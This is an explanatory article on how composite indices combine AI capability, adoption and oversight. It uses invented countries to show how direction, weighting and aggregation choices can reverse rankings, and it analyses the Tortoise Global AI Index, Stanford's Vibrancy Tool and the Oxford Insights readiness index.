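# Combining AI capability, adoption and oversight in one index when they push risk in opposite directions

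## How an index is built, and how one factor can raise or lower danger

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. An indicator is a single measured quantity, such as average years of schooling or the number of AI laws a parliament has passed. Governments, newspapers and international bodies use composite indices to compare countries on things that nobody can measure directly, like innovation or corruption. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990, combines health, education and income into one number per country.

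Several AI indices have appeared within about a decade. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, written by Puerta Pereira for the Portulans Institute, a research organisation, compares nine of the main ones. Seven produce an overall score, nearly always by taking a simple or weighted average. Some of the nine focus on how far a country has developed and adopted AI, others focus on how it governs AI, and three try to do both.

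AI indexes commonly use three kinds of indicator. Capability is what the AI systems of a country, a company or the world can do, together with the means to build them, such as chips, researchers and money. Adoption is how widely and how deeply people use AI. Oversight covers the laws, institutions, testing and company practices meant to keep AI safe. In a readiness index, where a higher score means better prepared, all three normally count as strengths. A danger index, where a higher score means more risk, cannot treat them alike, because more capable systems can do more damage, better oversight should make damage less likely, and wide use may raise or lower the risk. This problem is greatest for catastrophic risk, meaning risk of harm that is very widespread and hard to reverse. Any formula that combines the three depends on assumptions about how each affects risk, so two index makers who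 agree on every measurement can still rank the same countries in opposite orders.

### From measurements to one score

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which OECD statisticians wrote with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Its ten steps are to develop a theoretical framework, choose the data, fill gaps, study the data's structure, normalise the data, weight and aggregate the indicators, test the index's robustness, return to the underlying data, compare the index with other measures, and present the results. The handbook acknowledges that building an index depends more on the modeller's craft than on settled scientific rules.

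Building an index starts with defining what it measures, because the definition determines which indicators belong. The handbook warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of innovation performance, for example, should count new products and leave out research spending, or count new products per unit of spending. In oversight, a regulator's budget is an input, while the share of AI models it tests is closer to an output.

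The available data narrow the choice of indicators further. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Stanford University ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". The team wanted to include the percentage of businesses that use AI, one of the most direct measures of adoption, but dropped it because the surveys covered too few countries. Where a country lacked a figure for some other indicator, they used the median of all countries that year.

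Each indicator also needs a direction, or sign, which sets whether a higher value raises or lowers the index. The ten-step checklist of 2008 has no separate entry for this decision, but the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* covers it under normalisation, telling makers to adjust directions so that higher scores always mean better performance. For the Joint Research Centre's free index-building spreadsheet, Becker, Benavente and colleagues (2019), in *COIN Tool User Guide*, tell users to enter 1 or −1 for every indicator. Income gets 1 in an index of quality of life, and deforestation gets −1 in an index of environmental performance. Two features of these signs matter for AI. The sign depends on the concept being measured as well as the indicator, so the same indicator can carry 1 in one index and −1 in another. Within an index, each indicator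 has the same sign for every country, even if its effect differs between countries.

Normalisation puts indicators on a common scale so that different quantities, such as numbers of supercomputers and laws, can be combined. The handbook describes nine methods, three of which are enough to show why the choice matters.

- **Ranking** replaces each value with the country's position in the order.
- **The z-score** subtracts the average across countries and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.
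- **Min-max** subtracts the lowest value in the sample and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest, so that the laggard gets 0 and the leader gets 1.

The handbook calculates these for average years of schooling in 23 countries. Four of the countries show the pattern (a high rank number here means a high position).

| Country | Years of schooling | Rank | z-score | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
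| United States | 12.0 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 10.8 | 17 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Finland | 10.0 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Singapore | 7.1 | 1 | −1.58 | 0.00 |

Ranks discard the distances between countries. Norway, at 11.9 years, ranks one place below the United States, and Germany, at 10.2, ranks one place below South Korea, although the second gap is six times the first. Z-scores and min-max scaling keep the distances but are sensitive to extreme values. On a min-max scale, one country far ahead of the rest pushes all the others towards the bottom. For an indicator with a negative direction, the usual step after min-max scaling is to replace the score x with 1 − x.

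Min-max also makes every score relative to the sample. An oversight score of 1 means the best oversight among the countries included, which may still be poor. This is a serious problem for a danger index, because it could understate the risk. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, also lacked an absolute standard when they tried out AI-resilience indicators on Australia. Without an agreed ideal level, or scores for other countries, they found it hard to say whether Australia's results were adequate. Many of their data sources were themselves rankings, and they did not attempt an overall score.

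A weight sets how much an indicator counts in the combined score. Most indices use equal weights, but these are not neutral. If one pillar holds ten indicators and another holds two, equal weights on the indicators make the first pillar count five times as much. If two indicators largely measure the same thing, it can also be counted twice. Other index makers ask experts to set weights by dividing a fixed number of points. Fattorini and colleagues had four senior members of their own team assign weights and took the median for each indicator and pillar. They also let visitors to the website change the weights with sliders from 0 to 10.

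In a weighted sum, a weight is an exchange rate between indicators, as the OECD handbook points out, though people usually read it as a statement of importance. Suppose a readiness index gives capability a weight of 0.5 and oversight 0.25. A country that loses 0.1 on oversight gets its old score back by gaining 0.05 on capability, whether or not anyone would endorse that trade. An indicator's effect on the ranking also depends on how much countries differ on it, so an indicator with widely spread scores will change the order more than one with nearly equal scores, even at the same weight. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) presents a method for undoing this effect, so that each indicator contributes the share of variation the index's makers intended. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) offers a way to estimate the real influence of each variable and applies it to six existing indices, including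 the Human Development Index and two university league tables.

### Two means and what they forgive

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the normalised indicators into one score. Write x₁ to xₙ for a country's normalised values and w₁ to wₙ for the weights. The weighted arithmetic mean is

A = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

and the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies where the other adds and uses the weights as exponents, is

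G = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ)^(1 / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)).

Arithmetic and geometric means differ in how much compensation they allow, that is, how far a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) shows the extreme case with two countries. The first scores 0.5 on both of two indicators, and the second scores 1.0 on one and 0.0 on the other. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 for both countries, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. With less extreme scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is still 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3.

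The handbook has a similar example with four indicators. A country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 ties with a country with 6, 6, 6 and 6 under the arithmetic mean, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising a 1 to 2 increases the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while raising a 6 to 7 increases the second's by only 4%, so a government that cares about its rank has a reason to work on its weakest indicator. The geometric mean still lets high values partly compensate for low ones. Ruling that out entirely requires something like the minimum, which scores a country by its weakest indicator alone.

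The right choice depends on the index's purpose, and some index makers defend full compensation. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the method document for one of the governance indices, presents it as vital for putting countries at an early stage of development in context.

With a geometric mean, unlike an arithmetic mean, the result also depends on whether the index maker converts strengths into weaknesses before or after averaging. If a country scores 0.9 on one safeguard and 0.1 on another, the geometric mean of its strengths is 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a danger of 0.7. Converting each strength first gives weaknesses of 0.1 and 0.9, whose geometric mean is a danger of only 0.3. The results differ because a geometric mean lies closer to the lowest value than an arithmetic mean does, and on a danger scale the lowest value is the safest one. A maker who chooses the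 geometric mean because it exposes weak spots in a readiness index therefore gets the opposite effect by applying it directly to dangers.

### Capability against oversight

Three invented countries illustrate the problem of direction. Each has a score between 0 and 1 on capability, adoption and oversight. P is an AI power with fairly strong oversight, Q is a moderate user of AI with little oversight, and R scores low on all three. All means are arithmetic and equally weighted.

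| Country | Capability | Adoption | Oversight | Readiness | Danger, if adoption raises it | Danger, if adoption lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The readiness score is the plain average of the three columns, so P leads easily. The danger score, in the next column, also averages capability and adoption but replaces oversight with 1 minus its value, because oversight lowers danger. P's danger score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.67, again the highest. P can be both the most ready and the most dangerous country because the two scores measure different things using the same facts.

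Here, capability raises danger and oversight lowers it in every country. This is the easiest kind of conflict to handle, provided the index's maker has decided what it should measure. Fattorini and colleagues allow no negative weights, so a country's notable AI models, its private investment in AI and the AI laws it has passed all add to its score. That makes sense for "vibrancy", which they define as the level of AI activity, development and impact in a country. The United States came first for 2023 with 70.78 points, and China second with 36.41. The table can't be read as a ranking of safety, or upside down as a ranking of danger, because models and laws would need opposite signs in a danger index.

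There is decent support for counting capability as raising danger and oversight as lowering it. Gandhi and colleagues note that the risk of AI-assisted cyber, chemical and biological attacks depends partly on what the models can do. A table in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) matches catastrophic and existential risks with the capacities that address them, which are safety research, adversarial testing, control over deployment, independent verification, and warning systems that work across borders. Capability's sign is less certain, because Gandhi and colleagues also point out that advanced AI can supply safeguards against the threats it contributes to, such as AI-enhanced cyber defence. An index that gives capability a plain positive sign therefore assumes that offence outweighs defence.

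Standard quality checks can make an index worse. The European Commission pocket guide advises makers to look out for indicators whose correlation with the finished index is below −0.3, since a negative correlation usually means an indicator moves in the opposite direction to the others. In the made-up example, countries with more capability also have more oversight, which is plausible in the real world because rich countries tend to have more of both. As a result, weak oversight (0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 for P, Q and R) has a correlation of about −0.73 with the danger score (0.67, 0.63 and 0.43). Three invented data points prove nothing, but the same problem can arise with real data. The check would flag the oversight indicator, and a maker who dropped it or reversed its sign would have a more coherent index that no longer measured danger.

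### Adoption's two paths

Adoption is harder because it can plausibly both raise and lower danger. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on AI, the more can go wrong when a system fails or an attacker takes it over. But people who use AI every day learn its faults, and organisations that have run it for years may notice trouble sooner. Gandhi and colleagues propose indicators for cyber risk that include both effects. They list national reliance on digital services under vulnerability, the conditions that make a society easier to harm. They list AI literacy and AI-driven threat prediction under adaptive capacity, the longer-term measures that reduce the harm.

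The last column of the table shows the effect of switching adoption's sign. If adoption lowers danger, it enters the index as 1 minus its value. P's score then becomes (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.47, and the ranking reverses, so R, which has hardly any AI, ranks as the most dangerous of the three. The measurements, weights and formula are unchanged.

Those two columns are the ends of a range. Suppose a share s of adoption's effect comes through exposure and the rest through experience, so that adoption enters the danger mean as s × adoption + (1 − s) × (1 − adoption). P is the most dangerous country only if s is above 0.75, and R only if s is below 0.25. Q ranks first in between, and adoption doesn't affect the comparison when s is 0.5. A sign of 1 in the spreadsheet is equivalent to setting s to 1, and a sign of −1 to setting it to 0. Probably no one would defend either extreme for catastrophic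 risk, but a builder can enter only those two values.

When a factor can both raise and lower risk, an index can measure the two effects separately. Gandhi and colleagues do this with one set of indicators for exposure and another for the ability to cope. The argument then shifts from whether a factor raises or lowers risk to how much weight each indicator should get. Gandhi and colleagues concede that the relative importance of the variables, and the links between them, are difficult to determine. This approach also needs much more data than the share of firms using AI, which is already hard to get.

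Another option is an inverted-U transformation, which Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe for indicators where too much is as undesirable as too little. Their example is gender gaps, where a country should score best at parity and lose points in either direction. Something similar could work for adoption if danger were lowest, or highest, at some intermediate level. The index's maker would have to know that level, and the country data that go into an index do not contain that information.

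### When the effect depends on another factor

In the danger mean, an extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.033 to the scores of both P and Q, even though P has oversight of 0.7 and Q has 0.2. Most people who worry about AI would say that a more powerful system is a bigger problem in Q, where few people are checking on it. An arithmetic mean cannot reflect that, because each factor contributes regardless of the others. Changing the weights does not help, because each weight is the same for every country.

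An additive index assumes what economists call preferential independence, which means that the rate at which one indicator trades against another does not depend on the level of any third indicator. The OECD handbook calls this "a very strong condition". For an environmental index, it means that different kinds of damage neither reinforce nor cancel each other. The handbook cites laboratory experiments in which sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harmed plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. An additive index of those four pollutants would understate the damage where all four are high, and the size of the error is not easy to work out afterwards.

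AI indices have the same weakness. Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, object that they typically use weighted sums, which cannot represent interactions among factors. They propose the Choquet integral, a formula that can include interactions between pairs of factors. In the version they use, two factors that reinforce each other add an extra term based on the smaller of the two, so a country benefits from it only to the extent that it has both. Two factors that overlap add a term based on the larger, so having both raises the score little more than having one.

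The formula could, in principle, represent capability becoming more dangerous as oversight weakens. Campello and colleagues' version would not, because they derive the interactions from correlations between the indicators. That is a sensible way to reduce double counting in an index of AI development, which is their aim. But correlations show whether two measures tend to go together across countries, and it takes evidence about harm, or an argument, to establish whether weak oversight makes a capable system more dangerous. Multiplying capability by the weakness of oversight is a simpler way to build in the dependence, and it would spread P, Q and R differently from any of the scores in the table.

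One factor can even raise danger in some countries and lower it in others, depending on a second factor. For example, wide use of AI may build useful experience only where somebody collects incident reports and acts on them, and merely spread exposure elsewhere. Adoption should then lower the danger score in P and raise it in Q and R. The scores become 0.47 for P, 0.63 for Q and 0.43 for R, which makes Q the most dangerous country by a wide margin. This is a fairly natural account of AI risk, but a spreadsheet that gives each column a single sign can't represent it.

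Careful index makers test their choices by recomputing the index under many defensible versions (uncertainty analysis), then working out which choices cause most of the variation (sensitivity analysis). The handbook suggests varying which indicators are included, how gaps are filled, how data are normalised, and which weights and aggregation rule are used. It does not suggest varying the direction of each indicator, although changing a single sign was enough to reverse the order of P, Q and R.

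## The Global AI Index: how much the ranking depends on the weights

Tortoise Media, a British news company, publishes the Global AI Index, which ranks countries by their "AI capacity". Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* describes this as a country's ability to contribute to and profit from the global AI boom. Tortoise releases its data as well as its ranking, and Campello and colleagues applied uncertainty and sensitivity analysis to the 2023 data to test how far the ranking depends on the weights.

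Tortoise produced the sixth and latest edition, from 2025, with *The Observer*, a British newspaper. The United States ranks first, followed by China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, according to *Global AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary of the results by the technology company Comland.

### What Tortoise adds together

Tortoise sorts more than a hundred indicators into three pillars: implementation, innovation and investment. Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment (regulation and public opinion). Innovation covers research, which produces new scientific knowledge, and development, which turns that knowledge into products. Investment covers commercial ventures and government strategy. Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place* describes commercial ventures as private money for AI companies and government strategy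 as planned public spending.

Each country gets a score on each of the seven factors, and the index is their weighted sum.

In 2023 the weights ran from 0.26 for research and 0.24 for commercial ventures down to 0.04 for government strategy. All seven weights are positive, so Tortoise counts every gain in capability as an advantage, and none of the factors is about safety.

Saudi Arabia rose from 31st place in the Global AI Index in 2023 to 14th in 2024. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024) reports that a Tortoise analyst attributed the rise mainly to the Saudi government's promise to invest $40 billion in AI. The promise improved the country's position whether or not any of the money would go to testing or regulating the systems it bought. In a danger index, a promise to build that much capability would probably count against a country unless oversight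 grew with it. Changes to the index may also explain part of the rise, because Tortoise added indicators that year and expanded its coverage from 62 countries to 83.

The 2024 edition combines scale indicators, which measure a country's total AI capacity, with intensity indicators, which measure capacity relative to population and the size of the economy (Security Informed, 2024). Intensity helps Singapore, which has about six million people and ranks third. Rewarding intensity is reasonable in an index of national success, but it would make little sense in an index of catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model does the same damage whether it comes from a small country or a large one.

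### Recomputing a ranking many times

Index makers usually choose one option at each stage and publish the result. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (2005), by Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola, sets out a four-step method for checking how much those choices matter. The paper demonstrates the method on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations measure of how well countries create and spread technology and build the skills to use it.

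1. List the choices that a competent maker could have made differently.
2. Let a random number decide each choice. For example, a number between 0 and 1 could select min-max scaling if it is below 0.5 and z-scores if it is above.
3. Draw one random number for every choice, compute the whole index with that combination, and record each country's rank.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The result is a range of positions for each country, called its rank interval. A country that comes between 4th and 6th in nearly every version of the index has a fairly secure place, while one that ranges from 4th to 15th does not. If two countries' intervals overlap heavily, their published order means little.

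The analyst can also summarise the movement of the whole table in one number, the average shift in rank. With M countries, and rank₀ for a country's position in the published version, the average shift is

R = (1/M) × Σ |rank₀(c) − rank(c)|

where the sum runs over all countries c. If two neighbours in a table of four swap places and the others stay put, the average shift is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

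An uncertainty analysis covers only the choices the analyst varies. If every version uses the same doubtful assumption, the rank intervals do not reflect that doubt and may be too narrow.

### Finding the choice that matters most

Rank intervals show how much a result varies but not why. Sensitivity analysis divides the variation among the choices, and the usual tools are the Sobol indices, named after the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be the result of interest, such as the average shift in rank or the gap between two countries' scores, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the uncertain choices. V stands for variance and E for the average. The first-order index of choice i is

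S_i = V(E[Y | X_i]) / V(Y)

The first-order sensitivity index of a choice X_i is the share of the variance in the result Y that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on X_i. To calculate it, we average Y over all the other choices for each option of X_i, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y.

The total-effect index works the other way round:

S_Ti = E[V(Y | X_~i)] / V(Y)

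Here X_~i means all the choices except X_i. To calculate the total-effect index, we hold X_~i fixed, measure how much Y still varies as X_i changes, and average over the settings of X_~i. The result, as a share of the total variation in Y, is what would remain on average if everyone had agreed on every choice except X_i. When the choices are independent, the total-effect index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference comes from interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

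Two invented countries illustrate this. P is an AI power, and R has hardly any AI. Let Y be P's danger score minus R's, so a positive Y means P is more dangerous. Suppose the index's makers disagree about whether adoption raises or lowers danger, and about whether it should have the same weight as each of the other two factors or twice as much.

| | Adoption raises danger | Adoption lowers danger |
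|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.233 | −0.167 |
| Adoption's weight doubled | 0.325 | −0.275 |

If all four cells are equally likely, the variance of Y is 0.065. The column averages are 0.279 and −0.221, whose variance is 0.0625, so the first-order index for direction is 0.0625 / 0.065 = 0.96. The row averages are 0.033 and 0.025, so the first-order index for the weight is almost exactly zero. The weight still has an effect, because doubling it widens the gap in P's favour in one column and in R's favour in the other, but these changes almost cancel out in the averages. The total-effect index for the weight includes this interaction and is 0.04. An analyst who looked only at first-order indices would conclude that the weight has no influence.

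A real index involves more choices than this, and some of them, such as weights, can take any value in a range, so analysts estimate the sensitivity indices from random samples. The common sampling scheme needs N × (k + 2) recomputations for k choices, where N is typically in the hundreds or thousands. A computer can recalculate most country indices in a fraction of a second, so computing time is not a good reason to skip the test.

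### Stated weights and real influence

The first-order formula can also measure how much each indicator influences an index. In *Ratings and rankings* (2011 draft, published 2013), Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli let X_i be an indicator instead of a maker's choice. S_i is then the share of the variation in final scores across countries that can be predicted from that indicator alone. In many cases among the six indices they studied, this influence was very different from the importance the makers had declared. This often happens because indicators are correlated. When an indicator rises and falls with several others, its S_i also reflects their effect on the score. Correlation also frequently kept the makers from getting the balance they wanted with any set of positive weights.

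Campello and colleagues report correlations that allow a rough version of this calculation for the Global AI Index. The calculation assumes that countries' scores have the same spread on all seven factors and that the factors are linearly related. Under these assumptions, the third column below is the square of each factor's correlation with the weighted sum.

| Factor | Stated weight (2023) | Estimated real influence |
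|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Commercial ventures | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Talent | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Development | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Infrastructure | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Operating environment | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Government strategy | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The influences add up to more than 1 because the factors overlap. Development has little more than half the weight of commercial ventures but almost the same influence, because it correlates at 0.85 with research and 0.83 with commercial ventures. Talent has a slightly higher weight than development but clearly less influence. Research, commercial ventures, talent and development together make up 79% of the weight and are closely correlated, so the index largely measures the strength of a country's AI industry and science.

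Campello and colleagues use the same correlations to argue that research, which Tortoise weighted most heavily, should lose weight to avoid double counting because it overlaps most with the other factors. This criticism is fair if two factors correlate because they measure the same thing, but an index maker could defend counting both if they correlate because good research helps a country build good companies.

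### What random weights do to the ranking

Tortoise based its weights partly on how complete the data were, giving less weight to indicators with many gaps, and it acknowledges that the choice is subjective. To see how this choice affects the ranking, Campello and colleagues used stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a form of uncertainty analysis that usually focuses on the weights. They kept Tortoise's 62 countries, seven factors and data, drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for each factor, ranked the countries, and repeated this many times.

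The main output is a table of probabilities called rank acceptability indices. Each index is the share of draws in which a given country takes a given position. The method can also find the typical weights that put a given country first, which show what someone who prefers that country would typically value.

To combine the draws into one ranking, Campello and colleagues treated each draw as a voter and applied Condorcet's method. If South Korea ranks above Canada in more than half of the draws, it goes above Canada in the final ranking. The team used the Schulze method, a standard voting rule, to resolve any cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

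They did this twice, once with completely random weights and once with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, from research down to government strategy. These are the results for the 2023 top ten, using the weighted sum.

| Country | Published rank | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
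| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The top three countries keep their places when the weights change. The United Kingdom's fourth place depends on Tortoise's ordering of the factors, with research and commercial ventures as the most important, but not on the exact weights. When all seven factors count about equally, South Korea ranks higher, and Israel and Switzerland rank much lower. The positions of South Korea, Israel and Switzerland therefore mostly reflect an opinion about what matters in AI.

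Even tiny changes to the weights can reorder countries further down the ranking. When Campello and colleagues raised the weight of infrastructure from 0.11 to 0.12 and cut that of the operating environment from 0.06 to 0.05, Canada and South Korea swapped places. They present this as evidence that the index is fragile. It also shows that the two countries were practically tied, which readers could have seen from the scores but not from the ranking.

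To compare whole rankings, they used the Kendall tau distance, which is the share of all pairs of countries that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for exactly reversed ones. The published ranking and the rankings from completely random weights were about 0.30 apart, which means they disagreed on roughly 570 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries. When the random weights followed Tortoise's order, the distance for the weighted sum was still 0.26. Much of that movement happened below the top ten, where newspapers seldom report the rankings but governments in the middle of the table may care about them a good deal.

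Campello and colleagues conclude that their Condorcet rankings are more robust than the published one. With completely random weights, the typical distance between their rankings and the individual draws was about 0.1, compared with about 0.25 for Tortoise's. Some of that advantage is automatic, because they built their rankings by taking a majority vote of the draws, which puts those rankings near the middle. A middle ranking is sensible when nobody can defend any particular weights, but it is no more likely to be right if some factors matter more than others.

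### Letting factors interact

Random weights still leave the formula additive. Campello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the Choquet integral, which allows for interactions between pairs of factors. They write their version with minimums and maximums, and it simplifies to

score = Σ w_j g_j − ½ Σ I_jk |g_j − g_k|

The left part is the weighted sum, where w_j is the weight of factor j and g_j is the country's score on it. The right part adjusts that sum for the gap between the country's scores on each pair of factors j and k. The number I_jk, between −1 and 1, describes how the two factors interact. A positive I means that they complement each other, so the formula deducts points for a gap. A negative I means that they overlap, so the formula adds points for a gap, on the reasoning that a country strong on one has most of what the other measures. If every I is zero, only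 the weighted sum remains.

Suppose an oversight index has two factors, AI laws and enforcement, each with a weight of 0.5. Country A scores 0.6 on both. Country B scores 0.9 on laws and 0.3 on enforcement.

| | Weighted sum (I = 0) | Factors need each other (I = 0.4) | Factors overlap (I = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Country B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Country B's gap is 0.6, so the correction is ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 in either direction. Most people would say that laws are worth little without enforcement, and would choose the middle column. Campello and colleagues derive I from correlations, so two positively correlated factors get a negative I. If countries with more AI laws also tend to enforce them better, this method would lead to the last column and put B ahead, even though its laws go largely unenforced.

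All 21 pairs of factors in the Global AI Index correlate positively, so none of the interactions represents factors that need each other. Campello and colleagues set the sizes of the interactions in two ways. A closest-match method brings each interaction as near to its correlation as the weights allow, and an equal-proportion method makes every interaction the same fraction of its correlation. For research and commercial ventures, the most strongly correlated pair, the interaction is −0.19 with the closest-match method and −0.03 with the equal-proportion method.

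The difference comes from a constraint. To stop a higher score on any factor from lowering the total, half the sum of the absolute values of a factor's interactions cannot exceed its weight. Government strategy has a weight of only 0.04, and under the equal-proportion method its limit shrinks all the interactions to about a thirtieth of the correlations. The resulting score is close to an ordinary weighted sum. The closest-match method reaches the limit for all seven factors, so no factor contributes on its own. The score becomes a weighted average of eleven comparisons, each of which counts only the better of two factors, such as research and commercial ventures.

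With Tortoise's own weights, the United States, China and Singapore stayed in the first three places under both methods. Within the top ten, the equal-proportion method only moved South Korea ahead of Canada and Germany ahead of Israel. The closest-match method moved South Korea up to 4th, the United Kingdom down to 5th and Germany up to 6th. Under that method, Canada and Israel also each dropped two places, Switzerland rose one, and India replaced Finland in 10th. Across all 62 countries, the equal-proportion ranking ordered about 21% of country pairs differently from Tortoise's, and the closest-match ranking about 29%. The two methods use the same data, weights and correlations but turn correlations into interactions differently, so an uncertainty analysis should include that choice.

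When Campello and colleagues combined the closest-match method with completely random weights, South Korea overtook Singapore for third place. The United States and China kept the top two places in every ranking they produced.

### Weights that the reader sets

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool deals with disputed weights by letting users adjust them with sliders. A research director at the university says in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) that no other national AI index offers this. Fattorini and colleagues, who built the tool, list the lack of flexible weights as a limitation of the Global AI Index. The Vibrancy Tool has since had a 2025 release with data through 2024 and fewer indicators, according to the page for *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024).

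Even with the default weights, the two indices disagree about the order below China. Stanford's Vibrancy Tool ranks the United Kingdom third for 2023, while the Global AI Index ranks Singapore third. In the Vibrancy Tool, Singapore stands out mainly in the per-capita figures.

The Vibrancy Tool's sliders make clear that weights are a matter of opinion. A minister who thinks education matters more than patents can check whether that view changes the country's position. But a user sees one setting at a time and gets no rank interval, so it is hard to tell whether a result is typical. An interested party can also search for the weights that flatter a particular country. Sliders and random weights complement each other, since sliders show the ranking under one view of what matters and random weights show how much the ranking varies across views.

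Most visitors will probably see the default weights, which, like Tortoise's, partly reflect the state of the data. Fattorini and colleagues lowered the weights of several indicators on AI skills and hiring because their data covered only 69% of what they needed in 2023. They gave the economy pillar 8 points, citing the need for more indicators on adoption. They gave the responsible AI pillar 2 points, or 5.7% of the total. They say they have few indicators for it because the field is new, and the ones they have count submissions to research conferences.

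Giving less weight to badly measured factors makes sense if the aim is a stable score. In an index of danger, however, this rule gives oversight a small weight regardless of its importance, because oversight is much harder to measure than patents or investment. The index then mostly reflects capability, and readers can't tell whether a low weight means that a factor is unimportant or that its data are poor.

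### A wrong direction survives every test of the weights

Campello and colleagues drew no weights below 0, and the Vibrancy Tool's sliders also stop at 0. Neither method can reverse a factor scored in the wrong direction, because that would require a negative weight. Seven factors have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of plus and minus signs, and random positive weights test only one of them.

The invented countries P, Q and R show how a weight test can mislead. P beats Q on every factor, and Q beats R on every factor, so any positive weights produce the readiness order P, Q, R. That ranking would pass a weight test perfectly. But if capability and adoption count as raising danger and oversight as lowering it, the danger order depends on the weights. P comes out as more dangerous than R under most weights, but R overtakes P once weak oversight has a little over half of the total weight.

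If all seven factors of the Global AI Index counted as raising danger, the ranking would reverse exactly in every draw. The United States would come last instead of first, or first in a list of the most dangerous countries, and every rank interval would be as wide as before. The stable positions of the United States and China are evidence that both countries lead by a wide margin on most of what Tortoise measures, but they do not show whether leading is good.

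Analysts can use the same method to test the direction of each factor's effect if they include it among the uncertain choices. One such choice is s, the share of adoption's effect that raises danger through exposure. If analysts draw s at random between 0 and 1 and weight the three factors equally, P is the most dangerous country in a quarter of the draws, Q in half and R in a quarter. This result is far less reassuring than the readiness index's perfect score, and it assumes that every value of s is equally likely, which nobody has the evidence to justify. An analyst who can argue that exposure outweighs experience could instead draw s from the upper half of the range, and P and Q would then each rank as most dangerous in half of the draws.

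## The readiness indices of Oxford Insights and the IMF: adoption counted as a strength

Tortoise ranks countries mainly by their ability to build AI. Two other indices measure how ready countries are to use it. Oxford Insights, a British consulting firm, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the AI Preparedness Index. Both organizations regard the spread of AI as a goal, so anything that helps a country adopt AI raises its score.

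### Oxford Insights: six pillars

For the 2025 edition of the Oxford index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) asked how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars.

| Pillar | What a high score means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | The government has a clear AI policy, funds it and cooperates with other countries | 10% |
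| Governance | It promotes principles that protect people's rights and follows them itself | 15% |
| AI infrastructure | The country has reliable computing power and good data | 25% |
| Public sector adoption | The government tests AI on public problems and scales up what works | 15% |
| Development and diffusion | The AI industry is mature, and firms and researchers use AI | 25% |
| Resilience | The government manages the harms of widespread AI and prepares for new security risks | 10% |

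The weights in the last column are inferred from the published scores. A sum using these weights reproduces the totals for the United States (88.36), France (80.81), the United Kingdom (77.75) and five other countries to within 0.01 point.

About half the weight goes to capability and about a third to policy and oversight. Adoption has its own pillar and also counts toward development and diffusion, which includes local businesses' use of AI.

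Iida and colleagues acknowledge that AI creates larger and more severe problems as it spreads, takes on more consequential tasks and becomes more capable. Their resilience pillar is meant to cover the response to those problems, so they partly separate the benefits of use from the ability to cope with it. In the weighted sum, however, a country that loses 15 points on resilience regains its old score by gaining 10 points on adoption, even though more adoption adds to the problems it has to cope with.

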